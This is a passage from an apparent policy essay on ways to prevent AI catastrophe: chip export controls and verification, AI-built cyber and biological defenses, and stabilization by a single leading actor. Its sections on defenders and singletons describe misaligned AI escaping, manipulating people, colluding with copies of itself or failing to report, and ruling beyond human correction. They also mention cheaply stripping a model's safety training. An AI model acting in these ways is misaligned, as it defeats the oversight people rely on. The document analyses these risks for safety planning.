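Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to avoid leaving them idle. Nearly all of this memory comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron.

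Chip design used to be a clearer chokepoint than it is now. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors in 2023, but Google has its own design, the TPU. According to Epoch AI, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's chips and Google's, so a control on fabrication would still reach both.

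The finished chips go into data centers. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centers that can train large models, and they rent computing power to other developers.

Controls act at different speeds along this chain. A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day, while a ban on lithography machines may take years to matter because existing factories keep running. But a ban on machines is harder to evade than a ban on chips. Smugglers can hide chips in a shipment of servers, but an extreme ultraviolet machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it working.

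### Licenses, registries and location checks

Governments usually control chips through export licenses, which let them refuse a sale or attach conditions to it. Until January 2026, the United States refused by default to license exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It then began to judge applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the applicant must list any remote users in China and seven other places.

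A license covers the sale, but a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposal for an international registry that would record who owns each chip. Regulators would then need to check that the chips are where their owners say.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who worked with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to compare five ways of checking a chip's location. They found only two adequate: physical inspections and "pings", which time a signal from the chip to a trusted server and back. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

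Pings work because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow or missing reply doesn't show where the chip is, but it gives investigators a reason to visit.

The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of its annual defense bill, would require checks like these. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that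 the company could meet them. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the act's inspections are "periodic" and need not be random, so an owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand.

### Checking what a chip has trained

A chip in the right place could still be training a forbidden model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect this. Software built into each chip would store a short digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check them for tampering, and require the owner to match each fingerprint to a recorded run. Shavit expects that it would be very hard to construct a false record that leads to the same weights.

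Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip, because a large run uses many at once. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A month-long run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 1,300 of them. If inspectors check about 19,000 randomly chosen chips a month, they have a 90% chance of finding at least one with an incriminating snapshot. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had for nuclear facilities in 2021.

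A lower limit on the size of training runs requires more inspectors. The limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require about 2,300. Hundreds of thousands of older chips also lack the security features the design needs, and nobody has a reliable way to tell from a chip's activity whether it is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Until somebody finds one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips from the logging.

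### Training new models and running old ones

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen, and that number is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a model of a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, three years from now, a model as capable as one that needs 30 chips today would need about one chip. Chip control is therefore much better at preventing new models than at stopping people from using existing ones.

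Chip control works best against misalignment, because a takeover probably requires a more capable system than any that exists. A strict limit on training could keep developers from building one. If a dangerous system escaped, cloud companies could shut down the copies they found on rented computers, but copies on stolen or private machines would be harder to find.

Chip control does least against misuse. An attacker can download a model, and removing its safeguards may cost very little. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics processor and $200. Chip control also leaves a gap for specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A model for designing viruses that took as little computation to train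 would be far below any limit aimed at general systems.

Limits on chips could raise or lower the risk of conflict, depending on who faces them. If both sides accept the same limits and can check each other's training runs, neither has to fear that the other is secretly about to pull ahead. But if one side denies chips to the other, the weaker side may decide to act before the gap grows, and TSMC's factories in Taiwan are an obvious thing to fight over.

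Gradual disempowerment is the one route for which limits on running models could matter more than limits on training. An attacker needs a few copies of a model, but replacing a country's workforce takes millions. If each copy runs on ten chips and works around the clock, doing the work of 100 million people would take about 240 million chips. A cap on the world's stock of chips would slow this even if every model were freely available. But the cap would have less effect as models came to need fewer chips to run, and governments are trying to get more chips for their own economies.

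### What American controls have achieved

The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, a falling share, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power and would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8%. So smugglers evaded the controls on a large scale, but China still had far less computing power than the United States.

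Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing any, by renting time in foreign data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips must get a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centers that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

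"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, or about 760 H100s. In a little over four months, 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do as much computation as was used to train DeepSeek-V3. The rule counts linked data centers together, but a company that rents just under the limit at each of several unconnected data centers may still be able to train several models of that size.

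The rule could slow the leading Chinese laboratories considerably. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI may have to postpone its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. Both forecasts concern a rule that is barely two weeks old. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times its size.

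These controls do not limit how capable AI can become, because American companies may buy as many chips as they can afford. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centers were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. If those clients sign up, the same chips will train American models. This helps the United States stay ahead, but it does not prevent an American company from building a misaligned system or an American government from misusing one.

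### Ways around the controls

China already has enough chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates, made by different methods, of 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 54,000 H100-equivalents, 2% of the lower estimate, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under two months at 40% of peak speed.

Smugglers keep bringing more chips into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Location checks would make smuggling more expensive, but they would not detect a Chinese customer using a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

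China is also building its own supply chain. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips it can assemble, and its factories are less efficient without ASML's best machines. Controls give China a strong reason to overcome both problems, and relaxing them does not seem to remove that reason. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that H200 sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without altering China's push for domestic chips.

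A developer can also save computing power by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's owner has already done the compute-intensive exploration, and the copier learns from the results. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. American companies have begun to block it, and The Business Times attributes part of GLM-5.5's delay to their safeguards. So chip controls work better when companies also guard access to their models. Open-weight releases defeat both measures, because anyone can download the model and run it without a large cluster or the developer's permission.

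### How a fixed threshold stops binding

Laws about computing power often set a numerical threshold. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an American rule of January 2025 required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of that rule.

Suppose a law forbids all training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and that the cheapest way to build a certain dangerous system currently takes 8 × 10²⁶. The law prevents anyone from building it, with a good margin. But suppose better algorithms halve the required computation every year. It falls to 4 × 10²⁶ after one year, 2 × 10²⁶ after two and 10²⁶ after three. From then on, a developer can build the same system legally. In general:

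years until the threshold stops binding = halving time in years × log₂(computation needed today ÷ threshold)

Because of the logarithm, strictness buys little time. A threshold eight times lower would last only three years longer.

Most measurements also suggest that the compute needed falls faster than by half each year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that it halves about every eight months, which would cut the three years in the example to two. Epoch AI's more recent *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated that it falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. At tenfold a year, the threshold would last eleven months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates, and at that rate the threshold would last six months. But that estimate is a poor guide to how fast the compute needed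 for the first dangerous system will fall, because it covers models catching up with abilities others already have, and distillation may account for some of the gain.

A government could keep lowering the threshold, but enforcement would get harder each time. By Shavit's formula, halving the size of a forbidden run roughly doubles the number of chips to inspect. After three halvings, his estimate of 232 inspectors would rise to about 1,900, even if the world's stock of chips stayed the same. That stock is growing fast, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

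Sastry and colleagues reply that falling requirements do not make chip control useless, because the most capable models will still need the most computing power as long as larger training runs give better results. A regulator who watches only the largest clusters will therefore continue to see the newest capabilities first. This argument works well if the aim is to give society warning, but poorly if the aim is to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands, because a system that can help to end civilization is still as dangerous when it is three years behind the best models.

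### Whether a single chokepoint is too brittle

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Nuclear controls have worked, at great cost, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are public and rival states can match the best models within months. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the effort. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on this effort and neglected society's resilience.

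They are right about the breakthrough, as the threshold example suggests, but less convincing when they argue that there is no bottleneck. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the leaders partly by smuggling American chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Their success is evidence that the controls had large gaps, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if governments closed them. Moonshot's forecast suggests that closing even one could matter. ASML's machines are a physical bottleneck, although they restrain a country only until it can build its own or make do with worse ones.

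Kapoor and Narayanan also grant that a delay can help defenders prepare. How much it helps depends on how long the preparation takes. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital computers, attackers will have an equally good model in six months, and hospitals need a year to fix the flaws. Hospitals would then be exposed for six months, unless chip controls delayed the attackers by another six. The same delay would hardly matter for a problem that takes ten years to solve.

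### A tool for enforcing agreements

Chip control can make a limit on computing power enforceable, but it is not a common defeater by itself. It blocks nothing until somebody sets such a limit and applies it to everyone, including the countries that control the chokepoints. The earlier estimate of a 5% chance of an effective capability ceiling assumed that half of all agreements on a ceiling would work. If only one in ten would work without any way to count chips or inspect training runs, the 5% would fall to 1%, so chip control would account for four of the five percentage points. The estimate already includes those points, so treating chip control as a separate defeater would count them twice.

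Chip controls could do more if the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (which supplies essential materials and equipment) together limited the world's supply of advanced chips. They could do this without China's consent, and fewer countries would have to agree than for a global treaty. But the United States would have to hold back its own companies while China worked on a supply chain that the group did not control, which seems even less likely than an agreement between the United States and China. The option also disappears once China can make enough good chips by itself.

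## Defenses built with AI

Chip controls can delay attackers, but the delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare. AI could make that preparation much faster. If AI helped defenders more than attackers in every field, air filters and vaccines would protect people from a terrorist's virus, an escaped AI system would find few computers it could break into, and an army that invaded its neighbor would lose. Companies could keep building more capable AI, and governments would not have to agree on a limit.

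Whether defenses built with AI work depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. A common measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defense. If it takes $3 million to break through defenses that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. But Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define a separate balance for each objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. So AI could favor defenders in computer security and still favor attackers who use biological viruses.

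### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to deliberately shift these balances toward defense. Fortune (2023) described his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin thinks technology has done humanity enormous good, but he wants technologies that protect people to advance faster than those that can hurt them. He calls this defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". The "d" also stands for "decentralized" and "democratic", because a central authority that protects everyone could itself become the danger.

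Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), names three ways an AI might take over the world and matches each with a defense. It might hack computers, which calls for more secure software. It might create a plague, which calls for better protection against disease. Or it might persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, which calls for tools that help them judge what they read. He wants defenses that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

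The objection he finds most compelling is that there may be too little time. Defenses that take decades to build would be useless if AI reached human level in three years and became superintelligent three years later. He adds two stopgaps. Courts could hold the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every laboratory and power company a reason to secure its machines. Governments could also prepare to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, for example by making industrial AI chips stop working without weekly approval from several international bodies.

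Buterin expects such measures to work only for a while, since whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years. So if AI progresses quickly, his plan needs chip control to gain time for the defenses.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

AI will make both attackers and defenders more productive, so it matters what happens when both sides' efforts grow together. Garfinkel and Dafoe study this with a simple model of software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, and that the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender fixes whatever it finds. The number of flaws left for the attacker to use is then, on average:

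A × (1 − D/N)

If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if both find all 100. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army can't guard a whole border, so an attacker can concentrate on a gap, as Germany did in 1940 when it went around the fortified Maginot Line. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can guard every point well.

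The pattern does not hold everywhere. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, 9% of the missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as much, ten times as many missiles reach the ship. The defender could prevent this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that nothing could pass, but the interceptors would get in one another's way long before that. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think swarms of defensive drones might manage it because drones can hover and coordinate.

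So cheap AI labor favors defenders only where openings are limited in number and defenders can close nearly all of them. In software, defenders must also find old flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders have already withstood a similar change. For years, programmers have had tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see which ones make it crash. Anyone can download these tools, but they have mainly helped defenders, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan see language models as an improvement on these tools. They recommend building resilience by paying people who report flaws and by testing the software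 of schools, hospitals and power grids as thoroughly as that of technology companies.

They admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society recovered because those attacks were survivable, so its recovery is less reassuring about attacks that might not be.

Project Glasswing is the largest known attempt to give defenders a head start with AI. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and let them use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by May 22, and that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

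The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Six weeks is a short time to fix thousands of flaws, so the lack of patches doesn't show that the project failed. Anthropic has since said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the patches.

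But Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, so the delay matters a great deal. In the example where each side finds 90 of 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 left to use. If the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, the attacker has about 50. AI could write many of the patches, but someone must still check that each one works and install it on every affected machine.

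### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, many of the world's websites needed patching at the same time. About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP, and two flaws in it could let an attacker take over a server. Programmers had overlooked them for years. Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* is by an engineer who audited PHP in 2024 and reported two problems in the same part of the code, one of them only as a possible crash. Two years later, three teams independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks, because examining the unchanged code had become much easier.

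One of these teams, the security firm Calif, found the flaws in August through an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). A small group then kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while it prepared the fix. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Just before the release, identifying numbers for the flaws appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack.

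Krazit concludes that the process broke down at the crucial moment, but Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that it largely worked, because the biggest web hosts received the fix before the public did. Both conclusions fit the facts, since the secret held for ten weeks but leaked in the final days.

Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on October 17, four days before the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By October 26, one laboratory's decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread success.

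Three days later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, described a more serious case. The security company Dream had found that a suspected Chinese attacker used the PHP flaws to break into 24 firewalls, after narrowing a list of about 19,000 to 240 targets. Two of the 24 appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government. Dream also found traces of AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi.

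In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The response was expensive. Many websites shut down as a precaution, and Japanese banks went offline, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. But it is hard to tell how much damage the flaws would have done without it. Whittaker thinks people were lucky that the flaws were difficult to exploit, and warns that many servers are still unpatched. PHP's maintainers are short of money, and they now receive more bug reports while the number of contributors has stayed about the same.

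Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might lead different searchers to the same flaws more often. This would help defenders, because a flaw they find and fix would be more likely to be one the attacker was counting on. The case supports the prediction that searchers would overlap, since three teams found the same defect. But in the model a fix is immediate, and here it took ten weeks. Until the patch arrives, the overlap helps attackers, because they are more likely to find the flaw too.

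### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, in tests of unreleased models, each company had independently discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so correcting a programming error will not remove them. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies told the American government about the weaknesses. They had expected to switch to the new standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

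Defenders were fortunate that the companies which found the weaknesses wanted to report them, and that cryptographers had already written replacement standards because they feared quantum computers. Anyone who uses the old methods can therefore switch without waiting for new research. But Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so someone less cooperative may find the same weaknesses before everyone has switched. Switching also can't protect old messages, because a spy agency that recorded them five years ago can read them once it learns how to break the encryption.

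So far, AI has helped people who defend computers at least as much as people who attack them. Careful companies had the best models first, and they shared what they found. This advantage will last only while those companies keep their short lead over freely downloadable models.

### Biological defense

A vaccine is the closest thing to a software update for the human body, but designing one is often the quick part. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. AI could speed up the design further without much shortening the months of trials, manufacturing and vaccination that follow.

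Some defenses apply before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker needs materials, special equipment and practical skill as well as information, so defenders can intervene at each of these points. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Governments can track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find weak defenses. As with the border in the invasion model, partial coverage protects much less than full coverage, because an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. There are few enough suppliers for governments to require all of them to screen, though this gets harder as laboratories buy machines that make DNA on site.

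If an attack gets through, defenders need to detect the disease early and slow its spread. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042, when buildings already filter their air and people carry pocket air testers that can recognize a new virus within a day or so of its sequencing. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home when they are infected, and the outbreak disappears in two months.

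This can work because the defenses' effects multiply. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. Air filters that stop 40% of infections reduce this to 1.8. If masks and staying home then halve what remains, each person infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks, though neither measure would have been enough alone. But against a virus as contagious as measles, which spreads from one person to about 15 in a population without immunity, the same two measures would leave each person infecting about 4.5 others.

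Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests which defenses could catch up with attackers. Viruses can reach people in only a few ways, such as through air, water, food and touch, so defenders could in principle guard them all, whereas there are far too many possible viruses to prepare a vaccine for each. Air filters and good masks work against viruses that nobody has seen before, even if the attacker has better AI. But somebody has to pay for them and install them in millions of buildings before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the American government bad at this kind of work, which requires many agencies to cooperate over many years.

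Defense against biological weapons must also be far more reliable than computer security, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each serious attack, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds is about 63%. Containing outbreaks therefore matters more than preventing every one.

### Defenders that people can trust

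Secure computers and clean air would also obstruct a misaligned AI, since it could use the same weapons as a human attacker. In Project Glasswing, the defenders had a better model than their opponents because Anthropic shared Mythos Preview only with its partners. Defenders would lose that advantage if the attacker were a company's newest model, because they would have to rely on older, weaker models or on copies of the attacker. Those copies may share its goals and help it, or fail to report what they notice.

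Defenders can reduce this problem by using AI for work that people can check. An AI can write a program and a mathematical proof that the program lacks a certain kind of flaw. A small, well-understood checker can then verify the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI. The proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, so it would not stop an AI system from tricking an employee into revealing a password. An air filter is even easier to trust because it contains no AI.

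Other defenses have to operate during an attack. Detecting and stopping an intruder that acts within seconds probably requires an AI that can watch a whole network and shut parts of it down, and such an AI could do great harm if its goals were wrong. These defenses therefore need at least some aligned AI systems. If nobody can build them, these defenses are the most likely to fail, and they are also the ones society would need most urgently during a takeover.

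Defense against persuasion may be harder still. An AI can try thousands of messages and measure which ones change people's minds. It is harder to measure whether people changed their minds for good reasons, so training an AI to protect people's judgment is harder than training one to manipulate it.

### Shields that help attackers

Van Evera argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. If so, AI that made conquest harder would make multipolar conflict less likely, even between governments that distrust each other.

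This effect is hard to identify in the historical record. Some writers think the balance rarely changes, partly because death rates in conflict show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths do not measure the balance. For example, attacking a city with nuclear weapons is much easier than defending it, yet no country has done so since 1945, largely because governments fear retaliation.

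Better defense can weaken the fear of retaliation. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming missiles. If its rival launches everything, 100 missiles still get through, which is enough to destroy the country. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 95% of the rival's missiles, only 50 are left to launch, and 5 get through. The shield is much more useful to a country that attacks first, so the rival has reason to see it as preparation for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972, partly because of this problem.

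The tools of cyberdefense are just as ambiguous. A government that uses AI to find ten thousand flaws in common software can report them or keep them secret for use in a war, and its rivals can't easily tell which it is doing. Air filters, grain reserves and backup power stations are less threatening, though a rival might worry that a country suddenly preparing for a plague is planning a biological attack.

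A moderate improvement in defense may make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to keep the peace and any war is large. When offense has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive. So if AI improved defense only enough to reduce a very strong offensive advantage to a moderate one, both states would be worse off. With nuclear weapons, though, even a quick war could be catastrophic.

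### Loss of power without an attack

Better defenses would not prevent gradual disempowerment, which can happen without an attack. A secure computer network protects automated firms as well as it protects everyone else.

AI defenses could even weaken citizens' leverage. Rulers have often had to make concessions because they could not be sure of surviving a revolt or a mutiny. A government protected from its own population by AI-controlled drones and unbreakable networks has less to fear. Buterin's emphasis on decentralization partly addresses this, since he favors tools that spread power rather than tools that help whoever is already in charge. But even widely distributed tools would not restore the bargaining power people lose when nobody needs their work.

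### How far one favorable balance carries

AI can supply cheap expert labor to every kind of defense, so success in one field makes success in the others more likely. The same AI that finds flaws in software might help design air testers or check DNA orders. But defenders also have to install patches, fit filters and reassure rivals, and progress in one does little for the others.

Computer security has the best prospects, with perhaps a 60% chance that defenders will be able to prevent catastrophic attacks within ten years, because AI can do so much of the searching and patching. For biology the chance is perhaps 30%, because so much depends on equipment that governments have barely begun to install. For a misaligned AI as capable as the best defenders, it is perhaps 25%, because the defenders have to be trustworthy as well as capable. If these outcomes were independent, the chance of all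 three would be only about 4.5%. If they depended entirely on the same causes, it could be as high as 25%. About 10% seems reasonable, or more for people who expect AI progress to be slow.

Even then, defense would be only a partial defeater, because it would leave gradual disempowerment open and might do little about war. In the earlier example, where four equally dangerous routes together gave a 37.5% chance of catastrophe, completely closing misuse and misalignment would lower the total to 30%. A 10% chance of closing both would lower it by less than one percentage point. The reduction would be several times larger for someone who thinks those two routes account for nearly all the danger.

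## Early stabilization by a benevolent leading actor

Most of the defenses described above need many governments, companies and builders to cooperate. A single actor with much better AI than anyone else might be able to prevent catastrophe without their help. It could use its lead to stop every dangerous AI project and every would-be terrorist, then keep the peace while people worked out how to live with advanced AI. Stabilization here means using an AI advantage to end the period in which others could cause a catastrophe.

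### Singletons, pivotal acts, nannies and coalitions

Early stabilization could produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), calls a singleton: a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules from the background. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will probably form one eventually, perhaps because somebody gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it to keep others from catching up. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

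Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the leader's use of such an advantage a "pivotal act". On a LessWrong reference page, he defines it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. He keeps the definition strict so that researchers can't call every helpful project pivotal. The wiki entry *Pivotal act* gives a standard example of building self-replicating nanomachines and using them only to melt all graphics processors. Yudkowsky also describes a peaceful example, in which an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the scans at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they could do 500,000 years of alignment work in one year.

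In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny", a temporary guardian somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its task and avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or quickly making itself more intelligent. Within 200 years (an arbitrary figure, he admits), it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he connected the idea to what David Chalmers calls "motivational defeaters", reasons why humanity might give up trying to build vastly superhuman AI.

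In Amodei's version, a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI by scaling quickly and denying chips to its adversaries. It uses AI to achieve military superiority and offers to share AI's benefits with countries that support it. Eventually even its worst adversaries do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei describes this strategy in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which Max Tegmark quotes at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei adds that members would defend one another, reject AI-powered repression and keep full authority over their own affairs, and that ideally the whole world would join.

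### A company, a state or a machine

A company would probably have the best AI first, but it has no army and no legal right to stop anyone. Its government could seize its data centers as soon as officials discovered the plan. A state has force and legal authority at home, but it would need AI companies to cooperate, and other states would see its actions as hostile. An alliance would control more of the chip supply chain than any one state, but its members would have to agree before acting.

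An AI system could act faster than any of these and would not need people to keep agreeing. But people might be unable to correct its mistakes. Someone would also have to put it in charge, which Goertzel concedes would take either one party acting without permission or closer cooperation between powerful governments than exists today.

### Five premises

For stabilization to be a common defeater, five things must be true:

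| Premise | What it must block |
|---|---|
| Some actor gains a large enough lead | All four routes, since rivals without a clear leader could reopen any of them |
| Its AI does what it intends | Misalignment in the leader's own AI |
| It can stop rivals and misusers without starting a war | Misuse, multipolar conflict, and misalignment in other developers' AI |
| It uses its power well | Misuse by the leader |
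| It preserves or returns human self-government | Gradual disempowerment |

If only the last two fail, the leader has ended the race to build dangerous AI, but people may still permanently lose control of their future.

### Leads in 2026

Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. But he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is only a sixth to a third of the gap in his comparison.

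The mathematical results of autumn 2026 suggest that the two leading American companies are very close. Anthropic dates the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to October 16, and OpenAI released its own refutation on October 26. Both companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. Matching dates can exaggerate how close two companies are, because one may have had a result for months and published it only after hearing that its rival had it too, but both companies did have these results. Their public models are also close. In November, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied.

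A company trying to stabilize the world would use its best model, which might not be public. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell. One of the companies could therefore have a large lead that outsiders can't see. Both companies found the weaknesses in cryptography, which is some evidence against such a lead. But a discovery of that kind could give a single company great power if it kept it secret.

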